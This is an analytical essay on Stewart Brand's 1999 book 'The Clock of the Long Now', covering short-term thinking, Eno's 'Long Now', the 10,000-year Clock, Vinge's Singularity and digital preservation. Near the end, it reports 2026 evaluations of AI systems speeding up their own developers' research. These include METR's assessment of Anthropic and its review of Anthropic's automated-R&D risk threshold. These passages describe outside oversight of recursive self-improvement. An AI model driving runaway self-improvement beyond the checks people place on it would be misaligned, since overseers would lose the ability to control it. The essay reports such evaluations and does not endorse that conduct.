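# Stewart Brand's "The Clock of the Long Now" (1999) and its arguments for long-term responsibility

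## The case against short-sightedness, and Eno's "Big Here and Long Now"

*The Clock of the Long Now: Time and Responsibility* is a 1999 book by the American writer and editor Stewart Brand about how people might take responsibility for the distant future. Brand had started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture guide to tools and ideas, in 1968, and the WELL, an early online community, in the 1980s. The book contains twenty-five short essays. Its main question, which Brand states near the start, is how to make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare".

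Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, proposed the clock of the title in 1993. It would be a mechanical clock on the scale of Stonehenge that ticked once a year and sent out a cuckoo every millennium. Brand, Hillis, the musician Brian Eno and several others founded the Long Now Foundation in 1996 to foster long-term responsibility, and the foundation now calls Brand's book "a kind of founding manifesto". The Clock is meant to run for 10,000 years. Peter Schwartz, a board member, chose that figure because farming and civilization began about 10,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age, and he wanted to look equally far ahead.

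### A shrinking future

Brand argues that civilization has worked itself into a "pathologically short attention span". He reproduces a late-1998 project summary in which the Long Now Foundation named four suspected causes: accelerating technology, the short horizons of market economics, the election calendar of democracies, and the distraction of multitasking. On this account, the remedy has to get people thinking in centuries at least.

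Markets and elections shorten people's horizons through incentives. In *The Long Now*, a talk he gave in San Francisco, Eno (2003) described companies that fear their quarterly results and politicians who avoid any plan whose benefits come late, especially if the opposition might be in office by then. Technology and multitasking also shorten horizons, through their effect on attention. Brand told Jennifer Leonard (2003), in *Stewart Brand Interview*, that people naturally watch whatever moves quickly, such as the daily paper or the next financial report. He thought this was proper until it took up all their attention and they neglected slow work like training children and keeping decent universities.

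Fast technology also does a second kind of damage. Brand (1998), in *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview that appeared shortly before the book, observed that one could say more about agriculture in a hundred years than about the Web in ten. When people cannot see into the future at all, he argued, they stop feeling responsible for it. (The extreme case is the Singularity, Vernor Vinge's term for a point at which self-accelerating technology makes everything beyond it unpredictable.)

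Hillis complained that the future had been "shrinking by one year per year" for his whole life. When he was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000, and thirty years later they were still talking about the year 2000. This may have been due as much to 2000 being a round number as to a failing in the culture. Now that 2000 has passed, governments set climate targets for 2050 and argue over projections for 2100.

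The rest of the diagnosis is also more asserted than shown. The summary includes no measurements of attention span and lists only causes that "might be" at work. Elections alone probably don't explain the problem, since Americans have chosen their House of Representatives every two years since the eighteenth century. If political horizons have shortened recently, something else must have changed, perhaps the constant opinion polling that Eno complained of. The harm from short horizons is easier to see. Chris Castig's reader's notes, *The Clock of The Long Now by Stewart Brand*, quote Hillis's remark that some problems that are impossible for people who think in two-year terms are easy for people who think in fifty-year terms.

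### Eno's two distinctions

The phrase "Long Now" goes back to a party in New York. In *The Big Here and Long Now*, Eno recalls that a rich acquaintance invited him to a housewarming in 1978. His taxi took him through increasingly dingy streets to an industrial building with two drunks on the steps. At the top, he stepped out of the lift into a multi-million-dollar apartment. He asked the hostess whether she liked living there, and she said it was the best place she had ever lived. When he asked about the neighbourhood, she laughed and said that was outside.

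Eno called her sense of "where I live" the Small Here, because it stopped at her walls. A person with a Big Here also counts the street, the city, and ultimately the whole Earth as home. Eno then noticed that New Yorkers had an equally narrow sense of time. Careers rose and crashed within weeks, everyone seemed to be passing through, and hardly anybody thought two years ahead. He called this the Short Now. Its opposite, the Long Now, is a sense of the present that includes the past it grew from and the future it will shape.

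Eno's essay is separate from Brand's book. The Long Now Foundation published it and lists it, with a piece by Hillis, as one of two essays that Brand built on. The book has its own, shorter version of the party story. The current text of the essay looks back on the twentieth century and quotes Brand on the Clock, so it is probably later than the book's version.

Eno's argument starts from the power people now have to cause changes across the globe that will last for centuries, while their companies, parliaments and newspapers work to ever shorter deadlines. Success has also made people complacent, so they expect things to go on improving, although they might equally be living in the last good years before a new Dark Age. Their concern for others has expanded in space, into an increasingly "Big Here". They came to see slaves as fellow humans, stopped sending children down mines, accepted that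 women had a voice, and began giving money to strangers abroad. But they have not extended the same concern to their great-grandchildren's great-grandchildren, who will live in a world that people today are building half-consciously.

Eno cites the abolition of slavery as evidence that people can stop disregarding their descendants. Slavery had made some societies rich, and giving it up meant trusting in a way of life that nobody had yet seen. People gave it up anyway, and most now find the idea repellent. Eno hopes that disregard for descendants will come to seem just as uncivilised. He thinks the change would begin in imagination, with artists and designers giving people a chance to rehearse other values before they live by them.

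The point about power is the strongest part of the argument, since nuclear waste and carbon dioxide will outlast any government now in office. The comparison with slavery proves less than Eno wants. It shows that moral concern can widen, even against material interest, but enslaved people could speak, write, escape and revolt, and Eno guesses that their music helped others to recognise them as people. People in the year 4000 cannot reach us in any of these ways. Abolition also took legislation and, in the United States, a civil war, which Eno passes over when he writes that slavery "just stopped feeling right".

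In the 2003 talk, Eno made another argument, drawing on Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a study of rivals who meet repeatedly. Eno said that such rivals nearly always come to cooperate. British and German soldiers who faced each other for weeks in the First World War stopped shelling one another, until their commanders rotated the units to break up the truces. This is a good argument for long-term thinking among people who expect to keep dealing with each other, but it does not apply to remote descendants, who cannot reward or punish us for how we treat them.

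### The longest good

Brand's own moral argument is a single sentence, which Castig places on page 8. Brand writes that the utilitarian slogan "the greatest good for the greatest number" must mean "the longest good", because most of the people an action affects are "always yet to come".

Besides the head-count, the argument requires that future people matter as much as living ones and that people today can choose how they influence future lives. The word "always" is also too strong. If humanity ends one day, then for the last few generations most of the people affected will already have been born. Brand's sentence holds only for a species with a long future ahead of it, which is part of what he wants people to secure.

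In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman gave a reason to doubt that anyone can choose the direction. Ordinary acts change who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the effects spread for as long as there are people. An agent can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences. Philosophers now call this problem cluelessness, and it is nearly as severe as it can be over a span of 10,000 years.

Audiences raised a plainer form of the objection when they asked Eno for predictions. He answered that the foundation was trying to encourage a habit of thought, not make forecasts. He added that some judgments need no forecast. For example, it is hard to imagine a future that would be better with less fresh water. He also recalled that the foundation had considered the plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in a store meant to stay safe for 10,000 years. Members thought this was the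 wrong timespan because nobody could verify such a promise. They preferred a store that would work for perhaps a hundred years, after which people would think again and rebuild it.

In the same spirit, Brand proposes in his book a Responsibility Record, kept in a library that would accompany the Clock. One side in a public debate would pay to deposit its arguments, facts and predictions, along with dates for reviewing the file. The librarians would invite the opposing side to do the same. Years later, people living with the decision could compare each side's predictions with what had happened, and over time the library would collect many such cases.

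These are sensible ways of acting under ignorance, but they weaken the case for a 10,000-year horizon, since reviewing a decision every century requires looking only a century or two ahead. They also don't answer Lenman's deeper point, because the remote effects of keeping one's options open are as hidden as those of any other action.

Even if the effects were known, Brand gives no rule for weighing a loss today against a gain in the year 3000. Economists usually apply a discount rate, which shrinks a benefit for every year of delay. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit now, and one 10,000 years away counts for almost nothing. In 1928, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on weak imagination, a diagnosis close to Eno's.

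Brand seems to agree with Ramsey. He recommends treating the next ten thousand years "as if it were next week", which leaves no room for discounting the future. But if the majority of people are always still to come, every generation has the same reason to give up its comforts for the next, and none ever enjoys the result. Brand also quotes a Zen formula that asks for infinite service to the present and infinite responsibility to the future, but because both duties are infinite, the formula can't be used to decide how to divide a budget between them.

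A member of Eno's audience in 2003 asked whether it was rather effete to dwell on the future when so much needed doing now. Eno admitted that he should have dealt with the point better. He said long-term thinking is a different way of being immersed in the present, in which people follow their actions through to the consequences. This describes an attitude but doesn't settle how much weight to give the living and the unborn. Brand's best defence is that much of what he recommends is cheap or serves both groups. In the 1998 interview, he guessed that people comfortable thinking about the next 10,000 years would probably put more money into schools, which would benefit children already alive. He offers no guidance for cases where the two groups' interests conflict, such as expensive emissions cuts whose benefits arrive centuries later.

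### Why a clock should change anyone's behaviour

Brand's model was the photograph of the whole Earth. In an interview with The Sun, he traced the idea to a San Francisco rooftop in March 1966, where, on a mild dose of LSD, he thought he could see the Earth's curve in the lines of the high-rises. The designer Buckminster Fuller had been saying that people acted as though the Earth were flat and endless. Brand reasoned that a picture of the whole Earth would show them it was finite, and by the next morning he was making a button with the question of why nobody had seen such a picture yet.

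He credits the pictures that followed with setting off the ecology movement in 1970, and he hoped the Clock would do the same for time by turning 20,000 years, half past and half future, into "one containable thought". The historical claim is too simple, because Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed readers about pesticides in 1962, well before any such photograph. The image may well have become a symbol of a concern that already existed.

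The analogy also has a weak point, because a clock cannot show the future as a photograph shows the Earth. It suggests only that something may still be ticking then. Hillis regards this openness as an advantage. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (2024), he argues that science fiction helps people imagine particular futures, while the Clock leaves them room to imagine their own. He deliberately made the Clock hard to photograph, and accepts that most people will know it only as a story.

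Eno found much of the Clock's value in designing it. Anyone who tries to build a machine to last 10,000 years has to ask who will find it, what tools they will have and whether they can see how it works, and he found that these questions changed how he thought about the rest of his day. Hearing about the project might have a similar effect on visitors. In the Mail & Guardian's *Time for really long-term plans* (1999), he said that people begin to think as the foundation hopes once somebody asks them what they would save for 10,000 years. For the purposes of the book, Brand calls the Clock "strictly notional", a tool for thinking that would be useful even if nobody ever built it.

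There is little evidence that any of this changes conduct. Hillis reports that people often tell him they had never taken 10,000 years seriously before they heard of the Clock, and that the Clock has begun to appear in children's books. These are changes in what people talk and write about, and nobody seems to have checked whether they lead to different decisions. A writer in The New Atlantis doubted that they could, arguing that humans are made for shorter spans of experience and may be unable to feel so long a period as "now".

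### The reviews of 1999

The most searching review was *Lift buttons, libraries and the Bible Belt* (Anderson, 1999), by P. W. Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics at Princeton. He thought the case for the library was "palpable", because changes in computing were quickly making recent records unreadable and fanatics had often destroyed old ones. He found the case for the Clock less evident, and Brand's comparison with Stonehenge made him sceptical. He pointed out that Stonehenge has survived but now attracts the sort of irrationality that the foundation wants to combat. Monuments take their meaning from the cultures that build them, and being permanent and impressive may make a monument easier for later people to adopt for their own purposes.

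Anderson was also unsure about the founders. The board was full of people from computing and pop culture, and its first act had been to set up a website. He asked where the archaeologists, historians and literary scholars were. The complaint is fair, since these scholars study how institutions and texts survive, or fail to, over thousands of years. He still enjoyed the book and marked it up with mostly approving underlines, but ended by saying that he did not know whether one should take it seriously. Tim Cornwell, who reported on the project for the same newspaper, wrote that the Clock would be hard to take altogether seriously if not for the people behind it.

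Brand had anticipated part of Anderson's objection. His book presents the Ise Shrine in Japan as the model for looking after the Clock. Builders have replaced its wooden buildings with exact copies every twenty years for well over a thousand years, and its rites still mean something to the people who perform them. Ise kept its meaning because each generation had to learn the work from the one before, whereas Stonehenge lost its meaning when its builders' tradition died out, even though the stones stayed up. This answers part of the objection, but it relies on the Clock's keepers, rather than the machine itself, to preserve its meaning. Douglas Carlston, another founding board member, had already warned that an institution able to last 10,000 years might be harder to design than the clock or the library.

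Peter Warshall's review for the magazine *Whole Earth*, also titled *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), was much warmer. He called the book important and admired its spare prose and the many voices of Brand's friends. He had talked over the "time-shrine" with Brand and liked the idea that tourists might become pilgrims there. But he was unsure why considering ten thousand years should make anyone more responsible than considering twenty or two thousand. He asked whether Paul Allen of Microsoft had needed to think that far ahead before he paid to protect a forest. Warshall hoped the book's readers would help save California's last redwoods from logging. His doubt is in some ways harder to answer than Anderson's, because it applies even if the Clock keeps its intended meaning.

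### The Clock today

Brand told the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026 that the Clock essentially "has been built" and stands about 300 feet high inside a mountain in Texas. It was not yet open to the public, but he expected people to be able to see it at some point in "probably 10 years".

That date has moved a good deal. In 1999 the founders hoped to have a working clock on public display by January 2001. They built an eight-foot prototype, which is on display at the Science Museum in London. Jeff Bezos of Amazon then provided the Texas mountain and, according to GeekWire, $42 million. In 2018 the foundation's director, Alexander Rose, expected about two more years of installation and testing before visitors could come. Hillis wrote in February 2024 that he expected the Clock to be fully operational "in the next few years", and that nobody had yet worked out how visits would be run.

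The Clock's design has also changed since 1993. The temperature difference between day and night now powers it, and a beam of sunlight that reaches down the shaft around the summer solstice corrects the time. Ceramic surfaces eliminate the need for lubricants. The Clock keeps time unattended but does not display the current time automatically. Its dials show the date and hour of the previous visit until a visitor winds the mechanism to update them.

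Brand told Carroll again that he would like the Clock to resemble Ise more than Stonehenge, with a continuous line of people who know its history and purpose. The foundation will not supply these people. Hillis explains that it neither owns nor maintains the Texas clock, because caretaking requires a different kind of organization and more money than the foundation has. He expects the caretaker's main job to be protecting the Clock from vandals.

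## Accelerating technology and the Singularity

Accelerating technology is first on the Long Now Foundation's list of suspected causes of short-term thinking, and Brand's main example of it is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year since the first integrated circuits six years earlier. He predicted that the doubling would continue for ten more years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. Brand reports that the actual figure was around 12,000, and the usual statement of the law changed to a doubling every eighteen months.

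The book adds this up to thirty-seven doublings in fifty-six years, or about a 137-billionfold increase. The arithmetic is right, but the figure must be a projection, because fifty-six years from 1959 runs to 2015 and Brand was writing in the late 1990s. In its June 1999 review, the Mail & Guardian mistakenly reported that chips had already improved 137-billionfold. Forty years of doubling every eighteen months would have given about a hundred-millionfold increase, less than a thousandth as much.

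Brand was not alone in looking ahead to 2015. Florida State University's *Moore's Law*, a set of exercises from 2000, says most people expected the doubling to continue at least that long. It did, but the doubling time lengthened slightly, from eighteen months to about twenty. That was enough to make Brand's total at least ten times too high, since large processors in 2015 had roughly 5 to 10 billion transistors. The law has survived partly because people define it differently. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations* judged that it had held for fifty years "with uncanny accuracy", but used a doubling time of two years. At that rate, fifty-six years gives a 268-millionfold increase, about five hundred times less than Brand's figure.

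Brand thinks that rapid change makes foresight "both crucial and seemingly impossible". The Greeks distinguished *kairos*, the opportune moment, from *chronos*, time that lasts. He complains that people caught up in fast technology now attend only to *kairos*.

### The metaphor and its mechanisms

Chapter 4, "The Singularity," takes this worry to its extreme. Brand starts with a giant star that collapses into a black hole. Nothing, not even light, can escape from inside the event horizon, and at the centre is a singularity, where the known laws of physics fail.

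Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the idea to history. In stories he wrote between 1984 and 1986, a few people emerge from devices that had isolated them from time and find that the rest of humanity has vanished. They work out that inventions had once taken years, then months, then days, and that the record stops there. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that something like this would happen within his readers' lifetimes.

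Brand lists several ideas about what would set off the Singularity. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology, or engineering with molecules, expected tiny machines that could copy themselves. Others thought that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology would speed one another up until they merged into a new order of life. Vinge's own candidate was a machine intelligence, or a machine-enhanced human one, that overtook ordinary people and took charge of its own improvement. He also suggested that the internet might "suddenly awaken". Some enthusiasts expected what they called the "techno-rapture" in about 2035.

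Vinge's idea was narrower than Brand's. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) built on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Brand asks what happens if technology in general keeps accelerating, and most of the social troubles he fears could also come from Vinge's glut.

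All these mechanisms involve a feedback loop. In *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, an essay for *Time*, Brand (2000) contrasted them with the telephone, the car and the jet, which changed society for a while and then settled down. Engineers use new computer chips to design the next ones, so advances in computing help produce further advances. But such a loop runs away only if the tools improve faster than the problems get harder. Engineers had been using chips to design chips for decades when Brand wrote the essay, and the result was still a fairly steady doubling, because each generation was also harder to design and make.

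### Faster than exponential

The chapter reproduces a slide that Tom McKendree of Hughes Aircraft drew in 1994 for discussions about military contracting. The slide shows a series of technologies, each more powerful than the last and replaced sooner. The caption calls the combined curve "hyperexponential".

A simple example shows how much this differs from Moore's law. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the second takes 16.2 months and the third about 14.6. The total time for *n* doublings is 180 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. However large *n* is, the total never reaches 18/(1 − 0.9) = 180 months, or 15 years.

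| Doublings | Total growth | Time if every doubling takes 18 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 15 years | 9.8 years |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 30 years | 13.2 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 45 years | 14.4 years |
| 37 | about 137 billion-fold | 55.5 years | 14.7 years |

The thirty-seventh doubling would take about twelve days, and the hundredth less than half an hour. At 15 years the formula has no finite value, which mathematicians call a singularity.

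Nothing physical can double infinitely many times in a finite period, because factories take time to build, experiments take time to run, and both need energy and materials. If, for such reasons, no doubling can take less than six months, the first eleven doublings go as before, and growth then continues at one doubling every six months. After 15 years, about twenty doublings have produced a millionfold increase. That is a thousand times more than Moore's law would give, and it might well overwhelm a society, but the curve has no point beyond which it cannot be calculated. McKendree's curve also depends on a successor being ready each time a technology reaches its limits, and past successions do not guarantee the next one.

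### Whether the prospect changes behaviour

Brand argues that the prospect of a Singularity does harm before one occurs. People who expect it treat the decades beyond it as unknowable and stop planning for them, and haste "switches from a vice to a virtue". Society may also fragment, because some people keep up with each new technology while others feel its pull but can no longer see where it is going. He concludes that people should warn about the Singularity early and "begin to build in correctives".

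Brand gives little evidence that the future has come to seem unknowable. He says that people now talk about the near future in months and the distant future in years, but he doesn't say who or how many. Uncertainty about some things also doesn't have to make everything uncertain. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the foundation, the novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) tried to name what would still be true after the Singularity. He said that people would find most of their world banal and would still die, and that there would be several Singularities on different schedules. Vinge would have disagreed about death, since his most hopeful outcome included immortality. Because two well-informed writers differ on something so basic, Brand's "unknowable" is not much of an exaggeration.

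The evidence for the haste is better. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, had said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI. He also admitted that current revenues could not support the spending. Companies are therefore paying now for an event that may never come, much as Brand described. But they still plan ahead, because a data centre is an investment in the years after it opens.

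Rivalry could also explain the haste. Vinge argued in 1993 that the economic and military advantage of every advance in automation is so great that a government that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". On that view, a firm might think carefully about the next century and still rush for fear of a competitor, so a clock built to encourage long-term thinking would not slow it down.

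The claim about a divided society is partly true of any advanced economy. Few passengers can explain a jet engine, yet they fly without trouble. Brand's *Time* essay gives a better reason for concern. People can eventually understand natural biology because it "holds still", but they may never catch up with a technology that keeps changing. Fast but ordinary progress could divide society in this way, whereas a Singularity of the kind Vinge describes would leave the engineers behind too.

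Brand proposes no correctives in the chapter. Sterling offered some, not all of them seriously. He suggested that scientists could award a Nobel Prize for relinquishing dangerous work, that commerce could strip science of its prestige, or that, after a new technology had destroyed a few cities, a world government could hunt down the people who worked on it. In 2000 Brand wondered whether civilization needed a "not-so-fast button", but doubted that a free society could easily press one. He thought that fatigue, an ageing population and religious or political resistance might slow technology somewhat, and expected it to settle into a "dynamic middle" between optimists' hopes and pessimists' fears.

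### "He plans to sit it out"

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the Singularity "the Spike", thought Brand had missed the point. In *Re: Stewart Brand's The Clock of the Long Now*, a message to an online discussion list, Broderick (2001) complained that Brand sees a tsunami coming and explains, in effect, that he intends to sit it out. Broderick thought Hillis had done the same by describing a coming end of everything we know and then going straight on to plan a clock. But Broderick admired McKendree's slide, which he called the best picture of the Spike he had seen.

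The complaint is justified for the chapter's last paragraph, where Brand simply assumes that "we will somehow dodge it or finesse it". But he also says that the prospect of a Singularity changes behaviour "whether or not it will actually occur". If people neglect the next century because they expect a Singularity, and none arrives, they will have done damage for nothing. That is a good reason to keep planning under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that a 10,000-year clock would be useful if the Singularity did arrive.

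Brand later conceded part of this. Vinge spoke to the Long Now Foundation in February 2007, and Brand wrote in his summary of the talk (Long Now Foundation, 2007) that a Singularity "makes long-term thinking impractical". Vinge still thought a Singularity was the most likely outcome of the next few decades, so to talk about the long term he had to imagine that it would not happen.

Vinge supposed that software would never catch up with hardware. Huge software projects would collapse, as some already had at the FBI and in air traffic control, and strong AI would not appear. He described three futures that could follow. In the bleakest, environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and a war begins humanity's slide to extinction. In the best, population settles at about three billion, education spreads, and people live long enough to have a personal stake in coming centuries.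 He thought the third was more likely than either of these. In it, civilization goes through a cycle of catastrophes and recoveries, and the heroes are archaeologists and people who can salvage old software. His main advice for all three was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth.

These scenarios support Brand's case better than the chapter does, because they give long-term planners something specific to prepare for. A civilization that keeps collapsing and recovering would benefit greatly from durable records and people who could read them. But the scenarios assume that software will keep failing, which has become harder to believe.

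### The forecasts in late 2026

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to be created within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising this for decades, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Sterling joked in 2004 that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible, but this did little to test the prediction, since 2005 was only the start of Vinge's range, which now has about four years left.

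Some of the people building AI think the Singularity has already happened. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk has said much the same since January, on the grounds that AI is already superhuman at many things. Vinge's test was stricter. It required an intelligence that drives further progress by itself, and Axios noted that people were still choosing the research goals. Of the mechanisms on Brand's list, only machine intelligence now looks close. Self-copying nanomachines have not been built, and the internet has not become self-aware.

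The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

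METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing to increase over the next year. This is the loop that Good described, although people are still part of it.

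The people involved in AI development limit how fast it can accelerate. In a July note, METR (2026) considered what follows if Anthropic's researchers produce eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, then under a standard economic model their total output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, as long as the new code is as good as the old. The other half of the job limits the gain, so a runaway would need AI to take over that half too.

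Google's evidence is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of the work. On 29 November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true because AI can speed up many steps in a project while the slowest ones still limit its overall speed, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The same article reports that AI writes over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated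 human guidance or contributions.

This evidence doesn't yet show whether growth is hyperexponential or has risen once to a faster steady rate. In hyperexponential growth, doubling times keep shrinking, and METR compared only two periods. Repeating the study in a year or two would be much more informative.

Outsiders may not be able to judge the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Brand feared a world that only people near the leading edge of technology could understand. He expected everyone else to be shut out because the technology was too difficult, but in this case the cause is commercial secrecy.

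Anthropic has something like the early warning that Brand wanted, a threshold meant to signal that AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

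## Digital continuity and the fear of a digital dark age

Brand thought that as technology accelerates, new computers replace the machines, programs and storage media that held people's earlier work, so "the great creator becomes the great eraser". He made this argument in the book's chapter "Ending the Digital Dark Age" and in two essays, *Written on the Wind* (1998) and *Escaping the Digital Dark Age* (1999). A digital dark age is a period from which later historians have few records because nobody can read its files. To prevent one, Brand wanted digital continuity, which means keeping records usable as machines, formats and media change.

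Brand took from Hillis the contrast between earlier ages, which left good records on clay, stone, parchment and paper, and the period since the 1950s, from which more and more information is disappearing. He wrote that historians can read Galileo's technical letters from the 1590s but not those of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky from the 1960s. In the 1999 essay he added that all the early work at MIT's AI laboratory was lost. That claim was too strong, since hobbyists now run the laboratory's old operating system in emulators, programs that imitate one computer on another.

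Brand also quoted Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at RAND, who joked that digital information lasts "forever—or five years, whichever comes first". But in *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information*, Rothenberg (1999) wrote that he knew of few well-documented cases of important data being lost for good. The best-known scare concerned the 1960 US census, whose tapes became obsolete sooner than expected, but archivists copied most of the data and still had the original returns on microfilm. He added that people tend to save what they already know is important, so the worst losses might come to light only much later. This makes the fear hard to test, because people can't list lost files whose value they never recognized.

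### Three ways to lose a file

Suppose a novelist in 1984 typed a chapter in WordStar, a popular word processor, on a Kaypro computer and saved it to a 5¼-inch floppy disk.

The disk itself may decay. Brand estimated that magnetic disks and tapes last 5 to 10 years, and CD-ROMs 5 to 15. He said digital files "fail utterly", whereas an old audio tape just gets worse. That is an exaggeration for simple text, since one bad patch on the disk might destroy only a few lines of the novelist's text. Copying the disk before it decays prevents any loss, because digital copies are exact.

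If the disk survives, the reader still needs a matching drive, a machine that can use it, and software that can read WordStar files. In Rothenberg's estimates, a magnetic disk lasted 5 to 10 years but its format became obsolete in about 5, so the equipment usually disappeared first. Even a reader who recovers every bit has only a string of ones and zeros, and can't tell from the string alone how to interpret it. Rothenberg imagined a file that opens with the number 7, written 0111, to show that each character takes up seven bits. Someone who doesn't know that this number is four bits long might read five bits, 01111, and get 15. Another number could give the length of the first, but the reader would then need to know the length of that number too. Some of the explanation therefore has to be outside the file, in a form people can read unaided.

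Finally, somebody has to pay for the upkeep. To keep the chapter readable, the novelist would have had to copy it to new disks and convert it to new formats every few years. WordStar's publisher would have earned nothing by helping, and the heirs might not know what was on the disk. Brand summed up the problem by saying that "there is no business case for archives". Peter Lyman, a former Berkeley librarian, told him that a book on acid-free paper lasts 500 years in a decently air-conditioned library, while librarians had to recopy digital documents at every change of technology, or every 18 months if that came sooner. Funding is the most basic of the three problems, because an institution with a steady income can deal with the other two. It is also the clearest example of the short-term thinking that the book criticizes, since people have to pay now for benefits that go to readers decades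 later.

### Remedies

Brand's essays list the practices that archivists were settling on: using the most common file formats, avoiding compression, logging every change, making several copies, and attaching metadata (information about what a file is and how it works). Brand thought regular use was even better. Religious texts, for example, have lasted because every age copies and studies them.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, saw how easily digital work can become unusable when a museum asked to show *Moondust*, a video game he wrote in 1982 for the Commodore 64. A small hardware change in 1983 had stopped the sound from working, and it took months to find a working set of 1982 parts, although Commodore had sold millions of the machines. Because there are far more files than people to use them, Lanier proposed keeping the world's digital archive in "artificial perpetual use"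 in a posting to a group planning the Clock's library. Autonomous programs would constantly open and run every file, including those no human had looked at for five hundred years. Whenever a hardware or software change broke something, the programs would reveal it while people could still adapt either the file or the system it runs on. Lanier admitted that adapting a work makes it less authentic.

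Brand worried that even robot users might break the chain, so he preferred a strategy with two paths. On the fast path, people or programs keep moving a file to new formats. On the slow path, archivists occasionally etch the current version onto a physically permanent disk. If the fast path fails, someone can start again from the latest disk. The Long Now Foundation later made such a disk from nickel, the Rosetta Disk, with microscopic text in about 1,500 languages, though the foundation describes the project as more symbolic than practical. The method suits text and pictures, but a permanent copy of *Moondust*'s code would still need a Commodore 64, or a very good imitation of one, before anybody could play it.

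### How the prediction turned out

David Rosenthal, an engineer who worked on digital preservation at Stanford, checked Rothenberg's forecast after about fifteen years. Rosenthal (2011), in *Are We Facing a "Digital Dark Age?"*, found that media did decay, and that recordable CDs needed copying every two or three years. But large collections moved to new media that often anyway, because denser storage saved space and power. CD drives were still everywhere in 2011. (Most new laptops no longer have one, but an external drive is cheap.)

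He found that no format in wide use in 1995 had become obsolete. Lanier had guessed that texts in an old version of Microsoft Word would start to vanish after about ten years, yet free software still opens them. When Microsoft announced in January 2008 that Office would stop supporting some very old formats, customers protested and the company backed down within a week.

Hillis had expected engineers to design for durability once they took the year 3000 seriously, while Brand thought librarians would have to demand it. According to Rosenthal, formats instead became stable because people who publish on the web don't control their readers' software, so a company that makes an incompatible change mostly drives away its own users. Businesses also developed emulators for their own purposes, which archivists could then use. Rosenthal suggested that the real digital dark age might be the period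 before the web, to which the novelist's WordStar chapter belongs.

Rosenthal estimated from the budgets of two large archives that keeping an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, would cost between $5 billion and $100 billion a year. (The unit costs he printed, 50 cents and $10 a gigabyte, are ten times too low for these totals.) He concluded that archivists would save less than a millionth of what people produced. Copyright added to the expense, since five hours of a lawyer's time cost as much as enough disk space for all academic literature. Many web pages had also come to differ for each visitor, so there was no single original to copy.

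Web pages often disappear when nobody is responsible for keeping them. In 2024, Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* reported that 38 per cent of sampled pages from 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 25 per cent of all pages sampled from 2013 to 2023. Most of the missing pages (16 of the 25 percentage points) had been on sites that still worked, so somebody had probably deleted or moved them. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), an Old Dominion University study covering a longer period, found heavier losses. Only 35 per cent of 27.3 million addresses archived between 1996 and 2021 still worked in 2023.

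Archives have recovered much of this. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked Pew's 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Counting archived copies reduced the share nobody could reach from about a quarter to a tenth. The improvement is partly an artefact, because the archive had taken in recent data from the same source that Pew sampled. Another 18 per cent of the pages were still online but had no copy in the Wayback Machine.

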